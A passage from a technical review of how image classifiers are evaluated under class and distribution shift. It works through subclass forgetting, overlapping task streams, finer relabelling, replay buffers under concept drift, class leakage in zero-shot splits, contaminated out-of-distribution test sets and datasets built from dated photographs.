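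Suppose a raccoon has the features (0.8, 0.6, 0), a bear (0.8, 0.4, 0) and a rocket (0, 0, 1). The dot product of the raccoon's features with themselves is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With the bear's features it is 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88, and with the rocket's it is 0. A training step that raises the raccoon's score for "medium-sized mammals" by one unit therefore raises the bear's score for that label by 0.88 and doesn't change the rocket's. After enough such steps, the network classifies the bear as a medium-sized mammal.

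If the network had already given the raccoon's correct label a probability of 0.95, the error would have been only 0.05, and the bear's scores would barely have moved. So new images cause little forgetting if they are similar enough to the old ones that the network already classifies them correctly, or so different that they share no features with them. In between, the features overlap and the errors are large. Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity.

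To test this directly, they trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes, then on images that blended those classes with a dissimilar pair in varying proportions. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions. This result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence about real subclasses than the bear experiment, because a blended image of a ship and a cat isn't much like a new kind of animal.

The similarity of two tasks also depends on what the network has learned to tell apart. A network trained only on two animals forgot less when the next two classes were animals than when they were objects. A network trained on two animals and two objects instead forgot the animals more when the new classes were animals. The first network had not been trained to separate animals from objects, so even its features for ships overlapped with those for cats. Forgetting is therefore hard to predict from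 a list of class names.

The bear result may also be partly due to CIFAR-100's arbitrary mammal groups, which separate raccoons from bears mainly by size. If both had a single "mammal" label, the same update would push both toward the correct answer. This kind of forgetting happens only when similar things have different labels.

### Five tasks, twenty labels

Lesort, George and Rish (2022) use a longer version of the subclass test in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their CIFAR100Lifelong has five tasks, each with one subclass from each of the 20 superclasses. The 20 labels are the same in every task, and no subclass appears twice. They froze a pretrained network and trained only its output layer, for five epochs per task. Since the features can't change, any forgetting must come from the output layer.

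The classifier still forgot the first task as it trained on later ones. Freezing the features keeps the representation of a ray unchanged, but the weights that connect it with "fish" are also used for flatfish, sharks and trout, and training on each new task changes them. Forgetting was less severe than when tasks bring new labels. One proposed reason is that all 20 labels are present in every task, so training can keep them balanced against one another.

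Some classifiers avoid this type of forgetting. A nearest-mean classifier stores the average features of each label and picks the label whose average is closest. With frozen features, these averages don't depend on the order in which the images arrive, so training on the five tasks in sequence gives the same final classifier as training on all the data at once. This classifier's accuracy was 65.6%. An ordinary linear output layer reached 70.4%, about 5 points higher, but only when it could train on all five tasks together.

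Lesort, George and Rish also measured how many labelled images are enough if someone trains a fresh output layer at the end of the sequence, on a random sample from all five tasks:

| Labelled images | Linear layer | Nearest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| 200 | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| 500 | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| all | 70.4% | 65.6% |

A thousand images, which is 2% of the CIFAR-100 training set or about ten per subclass, were enough to bring the linear layer within 5 points of its best result. Most operators can easily store ten pictures of each subclass. However, the frozen features must already suit the task. When the same researchers used a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 to classify all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, a linear layer reached only 17% even with the complete training set, so no method of updating the output layer alone would have made that classifier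 accurate.

### When the update leaves some labels out

An operator who gets an alarm about sharks may label a batch of fish and fine-tune on nothing else. The classifier then loses accuracy on labels missing from the batch, partly because it becomes biased toward the labels in it. In Tian and colleagues' formula, a label's logit is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the label's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant for that label. Training can raise the logit of a label in the batch by turning its weight vector toward the images' feature vectors, lengthening the weight vector, or raising the constant. The last two also raise that label's logit for other images.

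Suppose a classifier with subclass labels is given an image of a shark, and the image's feature vector has length 10. The cosine between this vector and the class's weight vector is 0.8 for "shark" and 0.6 for "ray". If both weight vectors have length 1 and there are no bias terms, the logits are 8 and 6, so the classifier correctly predicts "shark". Fine-tuning on rays and flatfish then lengthens the "ray" weight vector to 1.5 and shortens the "shark" one to 0.9. The logits become 9.0 for "ray" and 7.2 for "shark", so the classifier now predicts "ray", even though the feature vector is still closer in direction to the "shark" weights. Dividing each logit by the length of its weight vector would restore the correct prediction.

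Lesort, George and Rish saw this imbalance when they trained on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. After training, the last two classes had clearly longer weight vectors and larger constants than the other eight. When tasks brought new labels, output layers that ignore the length of the weight vectors usually did better than an ordinary linear layer. Removing only the constants made no difference, which suggests that the lengths mattered more on these datasets. The features were frozen, so these experiments isolate the imbalance in the output layer. Fine-tuning a whole network also changes the features, and correcting the scores can't undo that change.

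Another remedy is masking, in which each training image changes only the weights of its own label. This protects absent labels, and it helped when tasks brought new classes with new labels, but it hurt on CIFAR100Lifelong. Even with all the data available at once, masking cut the linear layer's accuracy from 70.4% to 16.4%, because the layer no longer learned to lower the scores of wrong labels. Masking can therefore be a bad choice when new subclasses arrive under old labels.

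In practice, unseen subclasses and unknown classes may arrive in the same stream. Another of their tests, Core10Mix, imitates this with video images of 50 objects in ten categories, such as cups and phones. The objects arrive one at a time, and the classifier must name each one's category. The first cup is an unknown class, and the other four cups are new examples of an existing label. So only 10 of the 50 arrivals bring a new label. The layers that did well with new classes, including the masked ones, also did well here, even though most arrivals had a familiar label. This is probably because each task contained only one label, so the other nine were absent. The choice of method may therefore depend more on the mix of labels within an update than on whether the new object is an unseen subclass or an unknown class.

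### Tasks that partly overlap

Real streams seldom switch from one set of classes to a completely different one. *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021) introduced i-Blurry, a design for partial overlap that has two settings, N and M. N is the percentage of classes that are "disjoint", meaning that all their images belong to one task. The remaining classes are "blurry", meaning that each has a main task but M% of its images appear in the other tasks.

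Take CIFAR-100 with five tasks, N = 50 and M = 10. Each task then has 10,000 training images:

- 5,000 come from 10 disjoint classes.
- 4,500 come from 10 blurry classes that have their main task here.
- 500 come from the other 40 blurry classes, or 12 to 13 images per class.

The second task contains 60 classes, of which 50 also appeared in the first, so the class overlap is 50/60 = 0.83. The change is larger than this figure suggests, because half of the images come from new classes and another 45% come from classes that had only 12 or 13 images each in the first task. For blurry tasks, a single overlap figure is of little use unless the designer also reports how many earlier images each class had.

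In this design, the classifier sees each image only once and may have to make a prediction at any time. Accuracy at the end of each task doesn't show how well it predicts in between, so the 2021 paper measures accuracy at regular intervals and reports the area under the accuracy curve. Two methods that both finish at 70% accuracy can score very differently if one of them was poor until near the end of training.

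Forgetting is harder to define in a blurry stream because the usual formula uses the accuracy at the end of each task, and the tasks have no clear end. Koh et al. (2023), in *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior*, make this point and propose a measure based on information theory instead.

The degree of overlap can change which method looks best. An appendix to *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) compares four replay methods on CIFAR-10 streams with more and more mixing. It measures mixing by the average number of different classes in each small batch of arriving images, where 1 means that the classes arrive one after another. ER is plain replay. DER++ also trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs on the stored images. The paper proposed the other two, which change the training error so that new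 classes disturb old ones less. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Classes per batch | ER | DER++ | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 44.5 | 47.9 |

DER++ was 2.8 points worse than plain replay with no mixing and 5 to 6 points better with moderate mixing. Testing only on separate tasks would therefore have led to the wrong choice between the two for a mixed stream. The last row may contain a copying error, because DER++ drops to exactly the same figure as ER while every other method improves. ER-AML led throughout, but its advantage over ER-ACE on the same images ranged from 1.2 to 9.2 points.

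Later designs make the stream less regular. i-Blurry keeps the number of disjoint classes and the number of blurry classes the same in every task, whereas in Si-Blurry, from *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* (2023), these numbers vary from task to task. This adds class imbalance, which is a problem because a network can learn little about a class that contributes only a few images. Researchers still use the design, for example in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026).

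### When the labels become finer

Sometimes the operator wants more detailed labels for the same kinds of images, such as "shark" instead of "fish". *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this case, called LECO. In its CIFAR-100 version, the first period provides 10,000 images labeled with the 20 superclasses. In the second period, the classifier has to predict all 100 subclasses, and the budget covers labeling 10,000 images with them. The "fish" images included sharks from the start, so the class overlap is 1 and only the labels are new.

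The money can go toward relabelling the old images or labelling new ones. If the classifier then trains only on images with subclass labels, the choice makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100: 65.3% for relabelling and 65.8% for new images, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The advantage of new images is that the old ones are still available with their superclass labels. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of using them, on CIFAR-100 and on iNaturalist, where 123 biological orders become 810 species:

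| Training data in the second period | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Old images, relabelled | 65.3% | 71.3% |
| New images only | 65.8% | 73.6% |
| New images, plus old ones with guessed subclass labels | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| New images, plus old ones with a separate superclass output | 68.7% | 83.0% |
| New images, plus old ones with guesses that must fit the superclass | 70.4% | 84.3% |
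| Old and new images, all with subclass labels | 71.3% | 84.5% |

The last row needs twice as much labelling, and the row above it comes within a point of it on both datasets. The method in that second-to-last row uses a network trained on the new images to predict the subclass of each old image, then corrects the prediction using the known superclass. Suppose an old picture labelled "fish" gets 0.4 for dolphin, 0.3 for shark, 0.2 for ray and 0.1 for trout. A dolphin isn't a fish, so its probability becomes zero. Rescaling the others to add up to 1 gives 0.50 for shark, 0.33 for ray and 0.17 for trout. The method also adds up the subclass probabilities within each superclass and trains the sum to match the old label.

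On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from keeping the old images, since guesses that ignored the superclass labels already reached 69.9%. The superclass labels helped more on iNaturalist, where there are 123 of them and each narrows the choice to about seven species on average.

On iNaturalist, starting from the old network gave 73.6%, compared with 65.7% for training from random weights on the new images. On CIFAR-100, the two methods gave almost the same result. Keeping the old network's features fixed was worse than either, at about 53% on CIFAR-100 and 51% on iNaturalist. A network that has learned only "fish" apparently lacks many of the features needed to tell sharks from rays, which fits Su and colleagues' explanation of why feature distances failed to identify unseen subclasses.

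Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new images, but they assume that labeling a new image costs the same as relabeling an old one. Relabeling ought to be quicker, because somebody who already knows that a picture shows a fish has to choose among five subclasses instead of 100. New images also have to be collected. Lin and colleagues answer that dataset curators usually relabel from scratch to avoid carrying over old mistakes. Where that isn't necessary, their conclusion might not hold. Another limit is that their class hierarchy only splits old classes into new ones. When the street-scene dataset Mapillary went from 66 to 116 classes, its curators also merged some old classes, and training on summed probabilities did no better there than using a separate output for the old labels.

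### When known classes come back looking different

In the tests so far, a class looks the same from one task to the next, but Ashrafee and colleagues let its appearance change. Their CIFAR100-CD divides CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. At two or four points in the sequence, classes from earlier tasks return alongside the new ones, with their images strongly corrupted using the kind of corruption Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. "CD" stands for concept drift, although the images' correct labels stay the same.

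The paper is mainly about replay buffers, which here hold 500 or 5,000 old images. After a change in appearance, the buffer is full of clear pictures of a class that now arrives blurred. Ashrafee and colleagues call their remedy adaptive memory realignment:

1. For each returning class, compute how uncertain a fixed pretrained network is about the stored images and about the incoming ones.
2. Compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between their cumulative curves.
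3. If the gap is too large, delete all stored images of that class and fill the empty places with new ones.
4. Continue training on the new task and the buffer.

They compare this method with full relearning, which trains on all the newly labelled images for each changed class. Replacing the stored images recovered about as much accuracy with far fewer labels. Once all 100 classes share the buffer's 500 places, each class has five, so an update takes five labelled images per class, whereas CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class.

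Ordinary buffers take in new images too slowly. Most use reservoir sampling, which gives every image in the stream so far the same chance of being in the buffer. To estimate how fast this replaces old images, the paper sets the chance of replacement at one over the buffer size for every new image. But in reservoir sampling, the chance that the t-th image replaces a given stored one is 1/t. After 25,000 images, another 500 would therefore remove a given old image with a probability of 500/25,500, or about 2%, whatever the size of the buffer. The case for deliberate replacement is therefore stronger than the paper's calculation suggests.

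On the shorter streams, made from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, a larger buffer made the effect of the change in appearance worse. Ashrafee and colleagues suspect that a network with a small buffer adapts faster because it forgets the old appearance. Larger buffers are usually recommended because storing more images reduces forgetting in streams without such changes.

Their mathematical argument for replacing everything has a hidden condition. If $g_{new}$ and $g_{old}$ are the directions in which the new and old images of a class push the weights, and α is the share of stored images that are up to date, the total push is

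$$(1+\alpha)\,g_{new} + (1-\alpha)\,g_{old}.$$

With α = 1, only the new direction remains, and they call this optimal. It is optimal only for the new appearance, which is fine if the old one never returns, for instance because someone has permanently replaced the camera. If the cause was a week of fog, the clear pictures in the buffer were still correct and the classifier will need them again. Keeping half of the buffer for each appearance would then be safer, though the classifier would adapt to the fog more slowly.

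## When does such a test mislead?

All these tests depend on a list of training classes and a list of later ones. If the network has already learned some of the later classes elsewhere, or if images labelled as an unknown class show a known one, the score does not measure what the designer intended. Even a split with correct lists may not resemble the changes a deployed classifier faces.

### Later classes that the network already knows

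In zero-shot learning, where a system has to name new classes from a description, researchers usually start from a network that someone pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then train a small model to relate the network's features to the descriptions. In *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), Xian and colleagues checked the test classes of four popular datasets against ImageNet's class list and found that the network had already trained on many of them. They drew new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them in ImageNet. The accuracies here are averages over the 13 methods they compared:

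| Dataset | Old test classes found in ImageNet | Accuracy, old split | Accuracy, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.3% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |

On AWA1, the six were the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. Removing them also changed the ranking. A method called SAE had the best score on the old split (80.6%) but came ninth on the new one (53.0%).

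The 16-point drop on AWA1 doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the new split has different animals, which may be harder to recognise. On aPY, more than half of the old test classes had leaked, yet average accuracy rose slightly on the new split, even though it has less than half as many training images. The new test classes were presumably easier in some other way. Better evidence comes from within the old splits, where Xian and colleagues found that every method was more accurate on the leaked classes than on the others.

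The ideal experiment would keep the test classes and pretrain the network again without them. One comparison on SUN comes fairly close. A method called SYNC reached a published accuracy of 62.8% with features from a network pretrained on Places, a photograph collection that shares classes with SUN. With features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, its accuracy was 59.1%. Some of this difference may not be due to leaked classes, since a network trained on scenes probably has better features for scenes.

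Later studies removed the overlap from the test set, which takes much less computation than pretraining again. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) uses the new splits and warns that its own high scores on older splits are inconclusive. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) also uses them and notes that tests on ImageNet itself never had this overlap. In those tests, the 1,000 pretraining classes are also the training classes, and all test classes come from the rest of the collection.

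The same rule ofounting any class used in pretraining as a training class would work for superclass tests. If the network was pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-100's shark could not be used as an unseen subclass, but its trout could, even though ImageNet has a salmon that looks rather like it.

### What is unseen for a model trained on the web?

A researcher can compare two class lists in an afternoon, but vision-language models such as CLIP have no class list. They learn from images and captions that developers collected from the web, in some cases billions of pairs. OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, and even a public one would be hard to check for a given class. A search of the captions for "shark" would miss a shark photograph captioned "our holiday in Cape Town", and would return photographs of San Jose Sharks hockey players and Shark-brand vacuum cleaners.

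If a model can name a class far more often than chance without further training, the class isn't new to it. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP this way in *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*. It was right on 46.9% of the images in a set of 120 dog breeds and 50.9% in a set of 200 bird species, so it plainly knew many of them. On 258 kinds of succulent plant it was right on 3.0%, where guessing would give 0.4%.

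However, a low score doesn't show that a class is unseen. CLIP matches pictures with names, and succulents have names like "Lime&Chili". Its training data may have included the plants many times under other names, or with no name. The difficulty of the images can't fully explain the low score, because a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the plants reached 77.8%. Ye and colleagues blame the uneven number of images per class, but that fits poorly with their own results on Stanford Cars, which they also count as uneven. A larger CLIP model reached 72.7% on that dataset after fine-tuning.

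Evaluators can still control a few things:

- They decide which classes enter the last stage of training. They should then describe the others as absent from fine-tuning, which is true, and not as unseen, which they can't know.
- They can run the same split on several networks, including one that starts from random weights. Su and colleagues did this for ImageNet-25, where pretraining reduced the calibration gap but hardly changed the accuracy gap.
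- They can photograph something that did not exist when the developers collected the pretraining data, such as a new model of car. A new photograph of an old class is not enough, since it rules out a memorised image but not knowledge of the class.

New car models all look somewhat like older ones, so they are better for testing unseen subclasses than unknown classes.

### Unknown classes with known objects in them

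Test images meant to show unknown classes can include images of the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets used for classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In several sets, a large share of the "unknown" images showed one of those classes.

Some of the contamination comes from the class lists. The Places set includes "hayfield" as an unknown class, but "hay" is an ImageNet class. Checking WordNet's hierarchy doesn't reveal all such cases. "Police dog", for example, is neither above nor below any other dog class, though most of its pictures show German shepherds. Other contamination is accidental and can't be found from the labels. For example, a photograph of the sky has an airplane in it, or an image of the "striped" texture shows a zebra.

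This puts a limit on the AUROC that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose a test has 100 images of known classes and 100 supposedly unknown ones, of which 20 really show known classes. The detector gives each of the 80 truly unknown images a higher score than every known image, so it ranks 80 × 100 = 8,000 pairs correctly. The other 20 × 100 = 2,000 pairs compare one known image with another. The detector has no reason to put either one higher, so about half of these pairs come out "right". The measured AUROC is (8,000 + 1,000)/10,000 = 0.90. If p is the contaminated share, the general formula is

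$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{perfect}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

Here are the shares for some of the sets, with the resulting AUROC:

| Test set | Images showing a known class | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 0.73 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
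| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.803 on the easy ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, higher than the 0.73 in the table, so a mediocre detector can beat a perfect one. This happens because the test counts rejecting a known object as correct, and a weak network often fails to recognise an object that is small, half hidden or in the background.

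Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges behind it. A vision transformer confidently classified the image as "orange", which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a failure to reject an unknown image. A ResNet-50 classified it as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a successful rejection.

Contamination can reverse a comparison between detectors. Let A be a detector's AUROC on the truly unknown images and B its AUROC on the contaminated ones. The measured AUROC is (1 − p)A + pB. With half of the images contaminated (p = 0.5), a strong detector with A = 0.95 and B = 0.50 scores 0.725, while a weaker one with A = 0.85 and B = 0.75 scores 0.80.

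Real detectors scored considerably better when Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four of the sets, and the Mahalanobis distance improved more than plain confidence did on each set. On Species, more than 85% of the mistakes counted against one strong detector were on images that contained a known class.

### Cleaning a test set by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses shown beside it to remind them what to look for, and removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible. They argue that software can't do this job, because a program able to find all the known objects would already have solved the problem the test is meant to pose.

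They are just as strict about classes, requiring that an unknown class not fit any name ImageNet gives a known class. They rule out the Sumatran orangutan because one ImageNet class is called "orangutan", even though that class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They allow the northern elephant seal because it has no external ears and so is not a sea lion.

The strict rule makes the answers clear, but it leaves out the ambiguous pictures that cameras often produce. "Orange" is a defensible answer for the flying fox photograph if the question is what the picture contains, but it is useless to somebody who wants to know about the animal.

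Some unknown classes remain difficult after the cleaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of images from known classes, then measured how many images from unknown classes it accepted. The best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals (as sea lions), 84% of donuts (as bagels) and 69% of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara). Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes to be varied and difficult, not at random, so the average error applies to that selection.

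A clean set of photographs can also miss simple failures. A ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis distance did well on NINCO, but in a separate test it accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, the kind a camera produces when its lens is covered.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set of 31,807 images, are both in current use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes them as reliable test sets, but it also recommends ImageNet-O, about a fifth of which shows known classes. ImageNet-O's makers looked for pictures that a classifier confidently assigned to a known class, which probably contributed to the overlap because the classifier must have been right about some of them.

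### Does pretraining inflate detection scores too?

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) criticizes ImageNet-OOD for taking its images from ImageNet-21K, which developers often use for pretraining. A pretrained network may have already seen these images, which would inflate its detection scores.

The evidence for this is weaker than in zero-shot learning. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K also contains, and found no substantial difference. The fur seal shows how a network can learn a leaked class in pretraining and still fail to reject it later. A vision transformer trained to name ImageNet-21K classes identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, but the detector that accepted 98% of them as familiar used a transformer pretrained on the same collection. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labels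 that include "sea lion" but not "fur seal" does not train a network to tell the two apart.

Pretraining methods rank differently on NINCO than in Bhatti and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K generally improved detection on NINCO, especially for feature-based scores, but transformers pretrained as part of CLIP and then fine-tuned did surprisingly badly given their high accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test, CLIP was far ahead of two networks pretrained on ImageNet.

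ICONIC-444 avoids both kinds of contamination because its 3.1 million images, in 444 classes, are new pictures of single objects. Krumpl and colleagues used a prototype of an industrial sorting machine, in which small items such as grains, nuts, sweets and pieces of glass slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue background. They ran one class at a time, cleaned the machine in between, and photographed each object only once, so there are no near-duplicates like those in CIFAR. They also used classifiers to flag suspicious images, which people then inspected.

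Each picture shows one object, so there are no other objects in the background. The label comes from the bag the object was in. This helps with the 12 types of wheat, which most people can't tell apart, but a stray grain of another type could go unnoticed. Krumpl and colleagues rely on food-safety rules and the plant breeders' own quality checks to keep such cases rare.

The dataset provides four classification tasks, with between 7 and 324 training classes. The almond task has seven classes of almond product, with other items from the machine as close unknown classes and public collections such as ImageNet as very distant ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detection methods and conclude that even the distant images remain a problem. The dataset's own pictures are new to every pretrained network, but almonds and coins aren't, so the dataset rules out memorised images but not familiar classes.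 Objects on a plain blue background also resemble food sorting much more than a street or a nature reserve.

### Fourteen years of photographs

None of this shows whether a constructed split predicts what happens when the world changes by itself. Studying that requires dated images. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) collected 951,176 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2007 and 2020. Their dataset, VCT-107, has 107 classes, such as car, laptop, skyscraper and lion, and covers five two-year periods separated by one-year gaps. The classes are the same in every period, so the class overlap is always 1.

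They trained a classifier on one period and tested it on all five. Accuracy generally fell as the distance in time grew, in both directions. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights varied most, and pretraining made the results more stable. For the following comparison, they froze several pretrained vision transformers and trained only a new last layer, on 200 images per class from one period:

| Pretraining | Largest loss of accuracy on another period |
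|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 (images without labels) | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-21K | 6.7% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 5.5% |

Pretraining leakage could explain part of this. DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on web images collected more than ten years after the first Flickr period, so a classifier whose last layer was trained only on laptops from 2007 may use features learned partly from laptops of 2019. That would make the loss smaller than for a network tested on images newer than all its training data. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet-21K photographs date from around 2010 and the network trained on them was more stable than DINOv2. Pégeot and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data matters most, which fits the two ImageNet results.

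With DINOv2, cutting the training images per class from 200 to 20 reduced the average accuracy loss on other periods from 3.8% to 2.0%. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on the training period (by 5.2%) than on the other periods (by 3.3%), though Pégeot and colleagues take this result as a sign that strong pretraining makes a model robust to change.

Updating the classifier reduced the loss of accuracy on earlier periods but did not improve it on future periods. The researchers added the periods one after another, kept DINOv2's features frozen and compared six ways of updating the classifier. Average accuracy over all five periods ranged from 92.6% for a nearest-mean classifier to 94.8% for RanPAC, which stores no old images. Retraining the last layer on all images so far gave 94.1%.

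### What changes in natural data

The losses were larger for human-made objects than for plants and animals. Cars and laptops look different from those of 2007 because of new designs, while lions look the same. In the terms used for constructed tests, several things happen at once under the label "car":

- New subclasses arrive, such as recent electric models.
- Appearance changes, because people have better cameras.
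- The mixture changes. Flickr's users in 2019 were not the same people, or in the same places, as those in 2007, so they photographed different cars.

Old subclasses also keep appearing, since people upload photographs of vintage cars in every period. The recorded date is when a photograph was uploaded, which may be years after it was taken.

VCT-107 has no subclass labels, so nobody can say how much of the loss comes from each cause. The losses are far smaller than the 29 to 46 points that Santurkar and colleagues measured on BREEDS, but the two results can be consistent. Suppose a classifier loses 35 points on images of unseen subclasses and nothing on others. If unseen subclasses make up 11% of the later images, the overall loss is 0.11 × 35 ≈ 3.9 points, about the average loss with DINOv2. A small loss spread over all images would give the same result. So a constructed split can predict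 how much accuracy a classifier will lose on images of new subclasses, but not how often such images will appear.

VCT-107 probably understates how much the world changes because of how its classes were selected. Pégeot and colleagues asked a language model for popular kinds of vehicles, food and other things, then kept the classes with the most usable pictures from 2020. An object that was common in 2007 but had disappeared by 2020 could not be included. Every class also has 80 test images per period, so the test leaves out changes in how common the classes are.

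### Four years of succulents

The succulents that CLIP could not name come from CDLT, a dataset of 11,195 images that Ye and colleagues collected over 47 months in 38 Chinese cities (journal version 2026). Experts labelled the species. Succulents change colour with the seasons, change shape as they grow and sometimes change colour permanently. Ye and colleagues call all these changes concept drift, using the term broadly.

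They trained each model twice, once on images from all seasons and once on an equally large set without the seasonal changes, and tested both on the whole year. These are some of the accuracies:

| Method | Network | Trained on all seasons | Trained without the seasonal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG | ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| NTS-Net | ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 70.0% |
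| Standard | vision transformer | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | vision transformer | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | vision transformer | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Ye and colleagues report a typical loss of about 5 points, but the loss varied by network. Across all the methods they tried, it averaged 3.8 points with ResNet-50 and 7.3 with vision transformers. The transformers were 6.2 points ahead when training covered all seasons but only 2.7 ahead when it didn't, so an ordinary test would have exaggerated their advantage. Both kinds of network were pretrained on ImageNet. Invariant risk minimization is meant to find features that hold under changing conditions, yet it lost as much as the standard transformer.

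CDLT's images are natural and span 47 months, but it is a less natural test than that suggests because the images are split by season rather than date. The test images therefore don't come from a later period than the training images. The results show what happens when someone photographs plants only in spring, but not how a classifier trained in the first year would do in the fourth.

### Abrupt and balanced, but with a known cause

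Ye and colleagues object that artificial drift can imitate any type of change but doesn't match real changes, which have no exact beginning or end, mix several types of drift, and vary in length. Most of the splits in earlier sections are open to this criticism. In the CIFAR-100 split with a class overlap of 0.5, half of all images suddenly come from unseen subclasses, and each subclass has exactly 100 test images. Outside a laboratory, a classifier would probably receive a few pictures a week of a new kind of vehicle at first.

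Drift alarms and update rules respond to the whole stream, so a good result on an abrupt, balanced stream is weak evidence of how they would work on a gradual one. The type of stream makes no difference to a frozen classifier, which processes each image separately.

Constructed splits are useful because their designer knows what changed. If accuracy on cars falls by 5% between 2007 and 2019, the remedy might be pictures of new models, from new cameras or from other countries, and an operator can't tell which from VCT-107. In a split such as Living-17, only the subclasses change, so Su and colleagues could compare that change with image corruption. Making the same comparison with dated photographs would require labelling their subclasses first. That labelling seems well worth doing for a few classes such as cars, because it would show what share of later images belongs to unseen subclasses.

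### New classes in a new style

*Beyond the Static World* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines new classes with a change in appearance while keeping track of both. It studies category discovery, in which a model first learns from labelled images of some classes and then receives unlabelled images of known and new classes in three stages. The model has to recognise the known classes and sort the remaining images into groups. The evaluation measures how well these groups match the true classes.

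One test uses DomainNet. The model starts with photographs of 225 kinds of object, and each stage adds 40 more. The later images include both photographs and another style, such as paintings or quick doodles. A second test uses 200 bird species, with 140 at the start and 20 more per stage, and mixes clean photographs with corrupted ones. Some new classes arrive gradually, with 70% of their images in the first stage, 20% in the second and 10% in the third.

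In the appendix, Feng and colleagues report accuracy separately for old and new classes in each style. These are the averages over the three stages for their own method, which did better than all eight earlier ones on both of these tests:

| | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, photographs | 73.3% | 54.2% |
| Objects, paintings | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| Birds, clean photographs | 68.8% | 47.1% |
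| Birds, corrupted photographs | 64.4% | 40.4% |

For the objects, testing on new classes instead of old ones lowered the score by 19 points in photographs, and switching from photographs to paintings lowered it by 35 points on old classes. Both changes together lowered it by 36 points, well short of the sum of 54, because new classes were hardly any harder than old ones in paintings. For the birds, new classes lowered the score by 22 points and corruption by 4, and the two together lowered it by 28, slightly more than the sum. Adding the drops from two separate tests would therefore have greatly overestimated the combined drop for the paintings but been nearly right for the birds.

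Class novelty may have little effect on the results for paintings, because all the labelled images were photographs and even a painted dog is unfamiliar, although "dog" is an old class. Doodles are an extreme case, with 6.2% for old classes and 7.1% for new ones. The old and new classes also contain different objects, so part of each difference may arise because some objects are harder to classify. Rotating which classes are old and which are new would have controlled for this.

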